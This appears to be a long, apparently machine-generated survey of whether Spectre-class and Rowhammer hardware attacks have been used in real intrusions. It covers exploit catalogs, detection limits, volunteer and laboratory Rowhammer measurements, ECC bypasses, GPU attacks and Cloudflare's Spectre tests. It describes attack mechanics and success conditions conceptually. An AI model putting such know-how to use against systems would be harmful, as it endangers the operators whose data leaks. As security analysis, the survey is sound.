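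Voisin hinted at the author without giving a name. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* reported how others supplied one. Users with a paid VirusTotal account could see the same file inside archives named after CANVAS, a commercial kit for testing a network's defences by attacking it. On 1 February 2018, less than a month after the flaw became public, CANVAS's maker, Immunity, had advertised a Spectre exploit that copied the same password file. Immunity did not answer The Record's questions, but its former chief executive appeared to confirm the match on Twitter.

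Criminals had access to it too. Pirated copies of CANVAS had been circulating in private Telegram groups since at least October 2020, and somebody had posted one on an underground hacking forum. The Record considered the pirated copies the most likely source of the upload.

A company was selling a working Spectre attack within weeks, and people who hadn't paid for it had copies within three years. But nobody has identified a victim, so this doesn't count as recorded use. A file uploaded to VirusTotal doesn't come with a record of where it has run. The Record pointed out that the uploader might have been a professional tester. A customer who ran CANVAS on a client's network would also have had the client's permission.

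The exploit had limited reach by 2021. Linux developers had fixed the weakness it probably relied on in 2018, and the program stopped when it encountered a common processor protection. An intruder with a pirated copy needed an old, unpatched machine, where ordinary flaws would often have worked as well. The Record expected abuse to follow, because attackers find it easier to adapt existing code than to write their own. More than five years later, there is still no known victim. That suggests attackers weren't interested, though a program that no scanner recognised could also have done some damage unnoticed.

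In CANVAS, a timing leak can also play a smaller part in an attack. Operating systems load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory so that intruders don't know where to aim. When the exploit could not look up the kernel's location, it could infer it from a processor timing leak that researchers had already published. Here the leak steals no data and only reveals the location, which the main attack needs.

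Attackers could plausibly use a processor leak as a helper step of this kind in a real intrusion, because attacks through ordinary software flaws may need the same information. No public account of a real intrusion appears to describe such a step, but it would be easy to miss because reports on break-ins tend to focus on the flaw that gave the intruder control.

### The US list of exploited flaws

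CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, maintains a list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It had 1,619 entries on 12 June 2026, according to *Vulnerabilities, cross-linked* on cyber.trackr.live, a website that republishes the catalog. Civilian federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a set date.

Neither of the two original Spectre flaws appears to be on the list. CISA separately grades the evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw as "none", "poc" (proof of concept) or "active", and a flaw on the list should have the grade "active". One Spectre flaw had the grade "none" in May 2026. The other had "poc" in the GCVE database's copy of a record last updated in May 2025.

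The evidence for Rowhammer and the later Spectre-class flaws is indirect. An entry requires a known attack, and neither Intel nor the Rowhammer specialists knew of one in 2025. Only a search of every entry could rule out an obscure exception.

These grades were assigned without thorough investigation. The record that grades a Spectre flaw "none" also links to public exploit code, which should have earned it at least a "poc". The list also suits Rowhammer badly, because each entry names a product and sets a deadline for fixing it, while Rowhammer is a physical weakness in many companies' memory chips that no patch removes. A single secret operation might never appear on the list either. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, writes that people often mistake it for a simple checklist, when it is meant to help defenders decide what to fix first.

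CVELogic's *CVE-2017-5753*, however, gives the Spectre flaw that CISA graded "none" a score of 93.84 percent on EPSS, an automated forecast. According to Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision*, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Taken literally, the score would mean that Spectre attacks are almost certain every month.

CVELogic lists no victim, and the main evidence it lists is public exploit code. The most likely explanation for the forecast is that Spectre resembles the flaws attackers do use, because it is famous, affects a huge number of machines, and has exploit code that anyone can download. The forecast may also draw on signs of attempted attacks that nobody has described publicly, so it is a reason to look for cases but should not be counted as a case itself.

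### How ordinary flaws compare

Most published software flaws have no recorded use either. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attackers have exploited about 6 percent of them. CISA's list contained about 0.5 percent (1,585 of 347,296) on 30 April 2026, according to *threatbook*, a personal dashboard of public data (7h3ram, 2026).

Recent exploitation rates are also low. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers exploited less than 1 percent of flaws in 2025, as CIO Dive reported. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 1.3 percent for flaws found with AI assistance and roughly the same for flaws in general.

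If each of *n* published hardware attacks independently had the same chance *r* of recorded use as an ordinary flaw, the chance of finding no recorded case would be (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to three of the counts from the previous section.

| What is counted | Chance of no recorded use if *r* = 0.5% | Chance of no recorded use if *r* = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 processor flaws on the Linux list | 94% | 45% |
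| 23 Rowhammer attacks on commercial systems | 89% | 24% |
| 218 side-channel and covert-channel attacks | 34% | less than 0.001% |

For Spectre and Rowhammer separately, the lack of recorded cases is not surprising even at the higher rate. At that rate, a group of 13 ordinary flaws would have no recorded use almost half the time. The lack of cases is surprising only for the largest count, and only at the higher rate. That count includes the 71 covert channels, which had no victim.

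The comparison favors hardware attacks in one respect, because many ordinary flaws are in products that few people use, which attackers have little reason to exploit. Spectre affected nearly every modern processor. Among ordinary flaws that are comparably widespread, the share with recorded use is probably well above 6 percent, which would make the lack of recorded Spectre attacks more telling.

The time that has passed is another reason to take the lack of cases seriously. Cyentia found that half of the flaws attackers ever exploit are first exploited within 139 days of publication. Spectre has been public for almost nine years, so although a first recorded attack could still come, the period in which attackers usually start exploiting a new flaw is long past.

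### Who would notice an attack

These figures count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Ordinary logs record operating system events, such as logins, opened files and network connections, and a Spectre-class attack can read a secret without causing any of them. The attacker's program typically reads memory it has permission to read and measures how long each read takes, so it looks like any other busy program.

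According to the discoverers' site, *Meltdown and Spectre*, antivirus software is also unlikely to catch the attacks in practice, although it could recognise a particular malicious file once somebody has identified it. For example, no scanner on VirusTotal recognised the CANVAS exploit, even though customers had been able to obtain it for three years.

Rowhammer changes data below the level that the operating system controls. Ordinary checks therefore miss the change, and it leaves no reliable trace that software can see, according to Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*. Error-correcting memory is a partial exception, because an attacker must first search for cells that flip, which causes errors that the memory hardware can detect and the operating system can log.

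Someone still has to read the hardware error log and suspect an attack, because overheating and faulty parts also cause errors. Root reports that a graphics processor under the GPUThor attack restarts and then alerts the administrator that it needs replacing. Most administrators would probably order a new one without calling an investigator.

An intruder who gains full control of the machine can also delete or forge its logs. Herrmann and colleagues propose storing a running summary of memory errors in a tamper-resistant chip, which a separate computer would check. The intruder could then stop new entries but not erase old ones. The researchers' prototype reliably distinguished Rowhammer from normal activity in tests on 20,000 simulated patterns of memory use. Real machines would be a harder test because they produce errors and unusual activity that a simulation may leave out.

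Few people are therefore in a position to notice an attack:

- **Cloud companies** can monitor counters inside the processor, which record events such as wrong guesses. Cloudflare does this, but its detector missed the attack by Schwarzl and Pedersen.
- **Investigators** may find the attacker's program after a break-in, because the attacker usually has to get it onto the machine by some other means, and that step may leave ordinary traces.
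- **Antivirus companies** receive suspicious files from around the world, but a file does not always lead them to a victim.

The owner of a home computer has almost no chance of noticing.

States have good reasons to conceal a successful attack. A target that learned of it could replace its machines and change the stolen keys, and the chipmaker might fix the flaw for everyone else. A state can also lower the risk of discovery by saving the method for a few valuable targets. British intelligence kept quiet about the French embassy's signals. Victims may stay silent too, since a cloud company could lose customers and a government would not want to confirm which secrets it had lost.

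### How much the silence proves

An example with invented rates shows how much depends on detection. Suppose each of the 218 attacks independently had a 5 percent chance of having been used, which would mean about 11 used attacks. Suppose also that each used attack had a chance *d* of becoming public. Then

P(no public case) = (1 − 0.05 × *d*)^218

If *d* is 50 percent, the chance of having no known cases is about 0.4 percent, so their absence would be strong evidence that attackers had used far fewer than 5 percent of the attacks. If *d* is 5 percent, that chance is about 58 percent, and the absence would be unsurprising. The chance falls below 5 percent only if *d* is above about 27 percent.

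The result depends only on the product of the two rates. If attackers had used 0.5 percent of the attacks and half of those had become public, the chance of seeing no public cases would again be 58 percent. The absence of public cases alone therefore cannot show whether the attacks are unused or used without being noticed.

The formula also assumes that detections are independent, so it overstates how much we can infer from a lack of detections. A monitor that misses one cache attack will probably miss similar ones, so for the same average detection rate, the chance of detecting nothing is higher than the formula suggests.

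The lack of recorded cases is good evidence that criminals are not using these attacks on a large scale, because each use is another chance for somebody to notice. If each use had a 1 percent chance of becoming public, at least one of 1,000 uses almost certainly would. Ten uses would probably all stay secret, so the lack of cases is poor evidence against a handful of careful espionage operations.

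### Cheaper ways in

Virus Bulletin argued in 2018 that most criminals are not attracted to attacks that read memory. It gave the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. It doubted that attackers had exploited Heartbleed widely, if at all.

Attackers do read a target's memory when it is easy. In April 2014, Canada's tax agency reported that somebody had used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers, and CISA later added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Heartbleed worked across the internet without prior access to the server, whereas a Spectre attacker usually needs a program running on the victim's processor first.

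An attacker who can already run programs on a machine often has simpler options than a side-channel attack. A stolen password lets an intruder log in as its owner and open files, and the login may look normal to anyone who checks.

Ordinary software flaws are also plentiful. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. A third of them were in content management systems, the software used to run websites. In June 2026, CISA's list linked 327 flaws to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

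Attackers can still use old flaws. Cyentia found that 38 percent of current exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old, presumably because some systems remain unpatched. Organisations are also taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of an annual study of data breaches.

AI is adding to the supply of known flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. The AI company Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Of these, 126 had led to published CVE entries, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had used one. Attackers do not use most of the ordinary flaws available to them, so a shortage is not yet pushing them to attack the processor instead.

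Heckel and colleagues disagree that Rowhammer is too unreliable to interest criminals, arguing that an attack that works on 10 to 20 percent of computers is already worth considering. This is reasonable for malware that spreads to thousands of machines, since its makers can accept failure on most of them. But they would also compare Rowhammer with an ordinary flaw that gives them control without a search for weak memory cells, and the share of vulnerable computers does not settle which method takes less effort.

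Time and money matter less to a state that wants one secret from one well-defended machine and can spend years getting it. Virus Bulletin acknowledged in 2018 that repeatedly reading memory might produce something useful in a targeted attack. Such an attack would also be the least likely to become public, because a careful attacker would use it only a few times.

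## How often Rowhammer works on computers in use

The best measurement of Rowhammer outside the laboratory is Heckel and colleagues' test with volunteers. Its result of 11.3 percent depends on the tools and the time available, as well as on the memory.

### How the volunteers' test worked

The researchers loaded around 3,000 USB sticks with a small operating system that ran the whole test automatically. Each volunteer started a computer from a stick, accepted the risks, chose a running time of at least three hours and left the computer alone.

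The software first tried up to five existing tools for working out how the machine arranges its memory, then ran up to seven tools for flipping bits. Over six months, volunteers uploaded 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Some tested the same machine several times, perhaps because the first ten people to run the test ten times could claim a T-shirt. Nobody knows how many people ran the test without uploading the results. If they held them back because no bits had flipped, the published share of computers with bit flips is too high.

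Most volunteers were security researchers, students and other people with a strong interest in technology. Heckel and colleagues point out that such people buy processors and memory from the same manufacturers as everyone else. However, hobbyists may keep old computers longer than most people do. Three in ten uploads came from machines with DDR3 memory, which DDR4 began to replace in 2014 and which is now two generations old. DDR3 turned out to be the easiest memory to attack.

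### What the test found

The layout tools succeeded on 371 of the 822 computers, and bits flipped on 93. Those 93 include some computers on which the layout tools failed, because two of the seven flipping tools don't need a layout. The share of computers with a known layout that showed flips is therefore lower than 93 in 371, or about a quarter.

The paper's figures for uploads, rather than computers, show roughly how large the overlap is. The layout step failed in 553 uploads, and 524 of those had no flips, so 29 did have flips. In total, 126 uploads had flips, so the other 97 must be among the 453 uploads with a known layout, which means 21 percent of those uploads had flips.

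| Type of machine | Uploads | Uploads with flips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 memory | 302 | 82 (27.2%) |
| DDR4 memory | 502 | 44 (8.8%) |
| DDR5 memory | 83 | 0 |
| Intel processor | 777 | 123 (15.8%) |
| AMD processor | 224 | 3 (1.3%) |

The figure for AMD is probably low because of the tools used. Most Rowhammer research has used Intel machines, and small differences between Intel and AMD machines can stop an attack from working. ZenHammer, the first tool to give good results on newer AMD processors, came out too late for the researchers to include.

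ZenHammer was also the only tool at the time that had flipped bits in DDR5, so the zero result for DDR5 is weak evidence that the memory is safe. Even if the 83 uploads had come from a random sample of DDR5 machines, the seven tools could still work on up to 3.5 percent of such machines, at the 95 percent confidence level. The result also puts no upper limit on how often a better tool would work.

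Longer tests were more likely to flip bits, which happened in 4.7 percent of three-hour tests, 10.6 percent of eight-hour tests and 30.7 percent of 60-hour tests. The 60-hour figure is a special case because those tests took place mostly in computer rooms at the researchers' own institution. Those rooms contained more than half of the DDR4 modules that the researchers counted as vulnerable. Computer rooms usually have many copies of one model, so the DDR4 figure depends heavily on what one institution bought.

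The test system uses a setting that provides memory in unbroken one-gigabyte blocks. An intruder normally needs administrator rights to enable it. Three of the five layout tools need such blocks, as do all the tools that worked well on DDR4. One of these tools, Blacksmith, found bit flips in 40 of the 44 vulnerable DDR4 uploads.

Heckel and colleagues call their result a lower estimate. That is reasonable as an estimate of how many computers have vulnerable memory, since most of the tools ran on fewer than half of the machines. But an intruder with only these tools and an ordinary user's rights could probably attack a smaller share of DDR4 machines than the published one.

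### Why laboratories reported higher shares

The earlier results ranged from 18 to 100 percent and came from different kinds of test. Mutlu and Kim's group used a special rig, whereas Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used ordinary software in 2015 and found flips on 15 of 29 laptops (52 percent). For DDR4, *TRRespass* (2020) flipped bits in 13 of 42 modules (31 percent), and *Blacksmith* (2022) flipped bits in all 40 modules tested. In 2023, Wei He and colleagues flipped bits in 6 of 33 modules (18 percent).

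Heckel and colleagues included both TRRespass and Blacksmith in the volunteers' test, so the same programs have results from both settings.

| Program | In its makers' laboratory | In the volunteers' test |
|---|---|---|
| TRRespass | 13 of 42 modules (31%) | 2 of 217 completed runs (0.9%) |
| Blacksmith | 40 of 40 modules (100%) | 40 of 299 completed runs (13.4%) |

The comparison is rough because some of the volunteers' runs may have been on DDR3, where neither program found anything, but that alone can't explain such a large drop. A researcher in a laboratory knows the hardware, can correct a wrong setting and can keep trying. The volunteers' software had to estimate the settings on unfamiliar machines, and a wrong estimate gives the same result as memory that isn't vulnerable.

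Small samples also explain why the laboratory figures vary so much. Heckel and colleagues note that recent studies all tested fewer than 50 modules, and most tested fewer than five. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* recommends larger and more varied samples, more attempts to reproduce published work, and a clear distinction between attacks under real-world conditions and theoretical ones.

*Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) describes laboratory tests of 1,580 bare chips, which caused bit flips in all except many of the DDR3 chips. Newer chips seemed more vulnerable than older ones in these tests, but DDR3 did worst on the volunteers' computers. Both findings make sense if the cells have become weaker while the defences have improved. Manufacturers pack cells closer together in each generation, which makes them easier to disturb, but an attacker on a real computer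 also has to get past any defences the manufacturer added.

### From a flipped bit to a successful attack

Heckel and colleagues looked for bit flips but did not try to take over any of the computers. They write that using their software for real attacks would require serious engineering effort.

According to *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021), an attacker has to get the operating system to place sensitive data in a row with a weak cell for a bit flip to be useful. The paper reports flips in 45 modules. In most of those from two manufacturers, more than 23 percent of rows had at least one weak cell, which would give an attacker many possible targets. Some modules from a third manufacturer had fewer such rows.

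The volunteers' computers varied even more. One tool found 34 flips across 33 uploads, while TRRespass found more than 46,000 across two. A machine with one weak cell counts the same toward the 11.3 percent as a machine with thousands, although a single weak cell is unlikely to hold data an attacker would want to change.

Time is less of an obstacle. Each of the seven tools took less than two hours on average to produce a first bit flip on the machines where it worked. One machine took more than ten hours, but an intruder could still wait that long on a server that runs for months without a restart.

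Heckel and colleagues consider bit flips on 10 to 20 percent of machines enough to interest attackers, and think better techniques could raise that share to between 20 and 40 percent. The share of machines that an attacker could take over is smaller, but the volunteers' test cannot measure how much smaller. An attacker with one particular target has to hope that the machine is vulnerable, and hours of trial and error could crash it before the attack succeeds.

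### Knowing how the memory is laid out

To a program, memory is one long range of addresses. The processor spreads those addresses over many banks of cells so that it can work on several banks at once. Processor makers rarely publish the rules for this mapping, which differ between processor models and between arrangements of memory modules. Without the rules, an attacker can't tell which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, and most Rowhammer tools can't start.

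Researchers work out the rules by timing memory reads, because some pairs of addresses take slightly longer to read one after the other than other pairs do. This step was the weakest part of the volunteers' test. Each of the five layout tools finished in fewer than half of the uploads, and the least reliable finished in 12 percent. The tools are academic programs that their makers had checked on one or a few machines, and on other machines they often crashed or ran out of time.

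Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *ρHammer* that every available layout tool failed on two recent families of Intel desktop processors, while their method recovered the layout in under ten seconds. Their way of flipping bits also produced hundreds or thousands of flips a minute on these processors, where the older way produced nothing useful. This supports Heckel and colleagues' view that the tools kept the 11.3 percent figure low, since hardware that had looked immune was vulnerable to a suitable program.

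Chen and colleagues' layout method needs full administrator rights. They expect the attacker to run it before the attack, which assumes that the attacker knows what hardware the target has. They tested four processors and seven DDR4 modules, so their results show that the newer machines can be vulnerable but not how many are. They also acknowledge that Rowhammer is becoming harder to carry out on newer platforms.

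### Defences that recharge threatened rows

An attacker has to drain a cell before its next scheduled recharge, so recharging all the rows more often leaves less time for the attack. Computer makers have doubled and even quadrupled the rate, but *TRRespass* cites earlier work showing that this is still insecure. A high enough rate would stop the attack, but recharging also keeps the memory busy when programs need it.

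Since DDR4, memory chips have had a defence called target row refresh. The chip detects rows that programs open unusually often and recharges their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and manufacturers do not publish how it selects them. TRRespass and Blacksmith succeeded against this defence in laboratory tests.

Some manufacturers' Rowhammer defences seem to work much better than others. In a test run by volunteers, Heckel and colleagues found 31.7 percent of Samsung modules and 28.6 percent of SK Hynix modules vulnerable, but only 2.4 percent of Micron's. They suspect that Micron's defence is better at detecting current attacks, or that researchers have unintentionally tailored their tools to the other two manufacturers' modules. Earlier studies found no such difference, so it isn't a reliable guide for buyers.

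*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that DDR5's built-in defense against Rowhammer has considerably fewer blind spots than the DDR4 versions, which explains why older attacks fail against it. The team then developed an attack that flipped bits in every module it tested. Tom's Hardware reports that the team, from ETH Zurich and Google, tested 15 modules that SK Hynix made between 2021 and 2024, all on one AMD platform.

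In the Phoenix researchers' attack, a program gained elevated privileges in 109 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer with default settings, according to Antipov (2026) in *Безопасность за чужой счёт*, a Russian news article. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls it the first such attack on a standard production desktop with DDR5.

The 15 out of 15 is consistent with the volunteers' 0 out of 83, because the volunteers' software contained nothing like Phoenix. The researchers did not choose the 15 modules at random. If they had, the result would imply with 95 percent confidence that at least 82 percent of SK Hynix's DDR5 was vulnerable. They also left out other manufacturers because analysing each defence takes so long. SK Hynix is the largest maker, so the finding could apply to a great many computers, but nobody can calculate from it what share of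 all DDR5 machines is vulnerable.

In October 2026, Antipov reported that AMD had released updates for Ryzen desktop processors that add further kinds of memory recharging to protect against Rowhammer, and that the new mode was now the default on motherboards with the latest version. No measurement of the resulting slowdown was available. The Phoenix researchers had measured a slowdown of 8.4 percent when they tripled the ordinary recharge rate, but AMD uses a different method. Owners who had tuned their memory by hand could now see errors and crashes, and switching back to the old mode removes the added protection. AMD accepted these drawbacks although no attacker is known to have used Rowhammer.

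The industry's standards body has added a more exact defence to DDR5, called per-row activation counting. It gives every row its own counter, so the chip can identify the rows under attack instead of relying on estimates. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Loaded Dice* that the feature is optional, takes up space on the chip and slows the memory down. Manufacturers therefore have reasons to leave it out.

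Intel's *Rowhammer: Whose Issue to Mitigate?* draws the lesson that "security assumptions have a finite lifespan". Any measurement of the share of vulnerable machines also goes out of date. The share can fall when owners install an update and rise when researchers publish a better attack, even if the chips stay the same.

### What error-correcting memory can and cannot repair

Many servers and workstations have ECC memory, which stores check bits with each word, a small group of data bits. The standard kind corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two.

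A toy code with the same abilities stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a stored 0 flips, the memory holds 0001. The closest valid pattern is 0000, and the hardware restores it. If two copies flip, 0011 is equally close to both valid patterns, so the hardware can only report an error. If three copies flip, 0111 is closest to 1111, so the hardware flips the remaining correct bit and the program reads a 1 instead of a 0, with no warning.

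Real memory uses a more economical code, typically with eight check bits for 64 bits of data. What matters is the smallest number of places, *d*, in which two valid patterns can differ. A code can correct *t* flips and still detect *t* + 1 if

*d* ≥ 2*t* + 2

To correct one flip and detect two, *d* must be at least 4, as in the toy code. Three flips can then leave a word one step from a valid but incorrect pattern. Other sets of three flips leave the word more than one step from any valid pattern, and the hardware reports those as errors.

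One flip per word gains an attacker nothing and may appear in an error log. Two flips in a word usually stop the program or the whole machine, which helps only an attacker who wants to cause disruption. To change data silently, the attacker needs at least three flips in one word, in a combination that the error-correcting code handles as a single error.

Researchers have bypassed ECC in ordinary computers several times, first on DDR3 in 2019. In a December talk, Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss (2025) listed an ECC bypass on DDR4 among the past year's new results. Most of the volunteers' results can't show how much ECC reduces the risk, because Heckel and colleagues broke them down by processor, memory generation, manufacturer and speed, but not by whether a machine had ECC.

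DDR5 chips also contain a small error-correcting circuit, called on-die ECC, that is separate from the ECC servers use. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reported that the ETH Zurich group said its work on Phoenix proved that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer". A plausible reason, given in a post on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, is that the circuit corrects stored errors only during certain operations or after long intervals. Flips could build up in the meantime.

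### Why scrubbing is too slow

A flipped bit stays flipped after the next recharge, because recharging restores whatever value the cell now seems to hold. On a machine with ECC, the wrong value can stay in the cell until a program overwrites it or the hardware writes back a corrected copy. Scrubbing is meant to shorten that time by having the hardware read through the whole memory at intervals and repair single errors before more occur in the same word.

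This works well against stray faults, which strike at random. Suppose they hit each word at an average rate λ, and the scrubber returns to it every *S* seconds. If faults are rare, the chance that two hit the same word between visits is about (λ*S*)²/2. Dividing by *S* gives the rate of double errors:

rate of double errors ≈ λ²*S*/2

Scrubbing twice as often therefore halves the number of double errors.

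Rowhammer flips do not occur at random times, because the attacker must drain the cells between two recharges, typically 64 milliseconds apart. Several weak cells in one word can fail within that interval, so the scrubber would have to get through the entire memory in less than 64 milliseconds to repair the first flip before the second or third occurs.

Ordinary memory is too slow for that. A 16-gigabyte DDR4 module making 3,200 million eight-byte transfers a second delivers at most 25.6 gigabytes a second. Reading the whole module once would take more than 0.6 seconds, about ten times too long, even if the computer did nothing else. A real scrubber is slower still because it has to leave most of that bandwidth to programs.

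Scrubbing can stop an attacker from accumulating flips in one word over hours or days. It may also find errors in memory that no program is reading, giving an administrator a chance to notice them. But it can't stop several bits in a word from flipping together, and a repaired word is as vulnerable as it was before.

### Graphics cards

Researchers only recently got Rowhammer to work on graphics cards, which have their own memory chips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and used them to damage another user's AI model on a shared card. *GPUBreach* (2026) used flips in a card's memory to gain higher privileges on the computer that contained it, even with a protection that limits which parts of main memory the card can reach.

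These early attacks produced so few bit flips that ECC could deal with them, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on. The later *GPUThor* paper compares the number of flips per bank on the same model of card.

| Attack on the A6000 | Average flips per bank |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2.0 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 5.6 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 14,311 |

Such an increase matters more for ECC than the raw numbers suggest. If *n* flips fall at random among *W* words, then approximately

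words with two flips ≈ *n*²/2*W*

words with three flips ≈ *n*³/6*W*²

Ten times as many flips therefore produce 100 times as many double errors and 1,000 times as many triple errors.

The formula fits the published results fairly well. On the most vulnerable card, an A5000, GPUThor found about 23,600 flips per bank with ECC switched off, and each bank holds about 4.2 million 16-byte words. For the four banks tested, the formula predicts about 265 double errors and half a triple error, and GPUThor found 306 and two. For GDDRHammer on the A6000, the formula gives about one chance in 1,900 of a double error in any one bank, which explains why ECC had been enough before GPUThor.

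With ECC switched on, GPUThor crashed the A6000 about once an hour. Root's article for Kaspersky, discussed in the previous section, credited the researchers only with crashes, but their paper reports that they also gained full control. ECC missed some triple errors. Double errors were also usable, because the card does not stop as soon as it detects one. ECC on this card is therefore much weaker than the simple rule about one, two and three flips implies.

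The paper doesn't show how many cards in use are vulnerable. The researchers tested four models, but they tested only the A6000 with ECC on. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable ECC, so people who rent those cards there can't follow NVIDIA's advice to turn it on. The attacker must be able to run programs on the card, either by sharing it with the victim or by already having a program on the victim's machine.

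The attack is also easy to notice. Across the four models, the researchers found 387 double errors for every two triple errors, so an attacker who waited for a silent triple error would probably crash the card many times first. After nine such crashes in one bank, or 512 in the whole memory, the card can flag itself as defective. An attacker who can use double errors needs fewer attempts, but each attempt still disables the card until somebody resets it.

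### What cloud companies could add

The volunteers' computers don't represent cloud servers well, because cloud servers more often have ECC and run many customers' programs at once. The abstract of *Phoenix*, a paper Google co-wrote, states that DDR5 "has shown an increased resistance to Rowhammer attacks in production settings". A large operator like Google could know this, but the abstract doesn't give the number of machines, tests or errors.

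An operator could run a tool such as Phoenix on a random sample of its own servers before customers use them. Separately, the operator's error logs could help show whether anyone is attempting an attack. Accidental faults tend to be scattered or to recur in one failing part, whereas hammering should produce bursts of errors in neighbouring rows while a particular customer's program is running. If the bursts stopped when that program was moved and resumed on its new server, a faulty memory chip would no longer be a good explanation.

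## Spectre-class attacks on live cloud services

Cloud companies have allowed researchers to test Spectre-class attacks on their live services, so the evidence here is better than for Rowhammer. Researchers read a secret across the boundary between customers on Cloudflare, in work done in 2024 and early 2025, and on Google's cloud in 2025. Both attacks reached the third level of success, in which researchers read a secret they planted themselves on a live service, but not the fourth, in which the victim is unwilling.

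### Cloudflare's first test

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for Cloudflare's customers on servers near the programs' users. Many clouds give each customer its own process or virtual machine, which the processor helps isolate. Cloudflare puts tens of thousands of customers in one process and relies mainly on software to separate them, because programs start faster that way. A Spectre attack inside that process could expose many customers' data. Browsers had the same problem, and Google dealt with it in Chrome by giving each website its own process.

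Cloudflare asked researchers at Graz University of Technology, some of whom had helped to discover Spectre, to attack the service. They worked on it in 2019 and early 2020. A company blog post, Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), reported that their attack read 120 bits an hour. At that rate, the time to read a 256-bit key is

256 bits ÷ 120 bits per hour ≈ 2.1 hours

Cloudflare described the test conditions as ideal. The researchers ran the service on an otherwise idle machine and timed the attack with a clock on that machine, whereas a real attacker would have needed one elsewhere on the internet. They read some forbidden bits but did not look for valuable ones. The research paper, also called *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), assumed that the attacker already shared a process with the victim. The result belongs at the first level of success, which covers attacks on equipment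 that the researchers had prepared.

Cloudflare expected a real attack to take days or weeks. By then the targeted memory would probably hold something else, since the company restarted every process at least once a week. It still built a defence that detects programs that make the processor mispredict unusually often and moves each one into its own process. Cloudflare could use a sensitive detector because a wrongly flagged program keeps working after the move, so a false alarm does little harm. The detector wrongly flagged about 20 of many thousands of programs.

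The detector caught the Graz attack and every other Spectre proof of concept that Cloudflare tried. But all of them predated the detector, so none was designed to evade it.

### The second test, on the production service

Martin Schwarzl, one of the researchers on the first study, now works at Cloudflare. In 2024 he and others began a new attack, this time on the production service with its defences on. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set out to prove three things the earlier work had left open: that an attacker could get into the victim's process and stay there, that a usable clock was available, and that the signal would still be detectable on a busy machine.

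Schwarzl and Pedersen call it "quite trivial" to get into the same process as another customer's program, even though Cloudflare has tens of thousands of servers. Cloudflare runs a customer's program on whichever server is closest to the request, and at the time each server ran all customers' programs in a single process.

Finding a clock was harder. Cloudflare stops programs from timing themselves accurately, but it can't stop them from exchanging messages with other computers, any of which can serve as a clock. A server 1,200 kilometres away was good enough, although the researchers used a clock on the same machine for their main results. The remote clocks could be wrong by up to a few milliseconds, around a million times the few nanoseconds that the attacker needs to detect. The researchers had to magnify the effect of each bit until it was large enough to measure, which took most of the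 attack's running time.

Their attack read up to 12 bits a second with 99.16 percent accuracy. A 256-bit key now takes

256 bits ÷ 12 bits per second ≈ 21 seconds

The second attack's rate is 360 times that of the first. This understates the progress, because the first attack ran on an idle test machine and the second ran on a server shared with Cloudflare's customers.

The increase undermined the reasoning behind the 2021 defence, which was that no attack could read anything useful within 30 seconds. The first attack would have read one bit in that time, while the second would read 360, enough for a 256-bit key.

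### How much help the researchers had

The researchers measured the accuracy figure by reading 128 bytes of harmless, known data, not by stealing the secret. Cloudflare had given them an internal debugging aid that located those bytes. An outsider would not have had it. They then carried out the complete attack on a login token in a second program of their own, finding the token's location themselves. They say only that this attack's speed and accuracy were "in line with" the earlier test.

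If errors are independent, one pass at 99.16 percent accuracy gives a perfect copy of a 256-bit key about 12 percent of the time. Reading every bit three times and keeping the majority value would raise that to about 95 percent and increase the time for the whole key from 21 seconds to 64. The errors are therefore a small obstacle if the attacker can stay in place for about a minute.

The researchers also chose favourable conditions. They kept both programs on one particular server and ran the main tests at night, when its processor was only 10 to 25 percent busy, to get "the best possible results". Over three days of measurements, the attack's first stage, which finds a usable arrangement of memory, succeeded less often when the server was busier.

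In a separate 28-hour test, the two kinds of memory read remained distinguishable in all 253 completed measurements, with a typical gap of 1.17 milliseconds. The gap shrank in the afternoon and fewer measurements finished, which suggests that other customers' activity slows this attack without stopping it. An attacker could wait until night or use a data centre where it is already night.

Cloudflare's servers are nearly identical, so Schwarzl and colleagues expect an attack that works on one to work on the others without adjustment. Rowhammer tools, by contrast, often failed on home computers because each machine was slightly different. Before the fix, close to 100 percent of Cloudflare's servers may have been vulnerable.

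### What Cloudflare changed

In their blog post, Schwarzl and Pedersen attribute the detector's failure to flag the attack to a limitation in Cloudflare's implementation, but the paper concludes that the flaws are fundamental to this way of detecting attacks. If the paper is right, anyone who relies on a similar monitor would have to replace the approach rather than correct the implementation.

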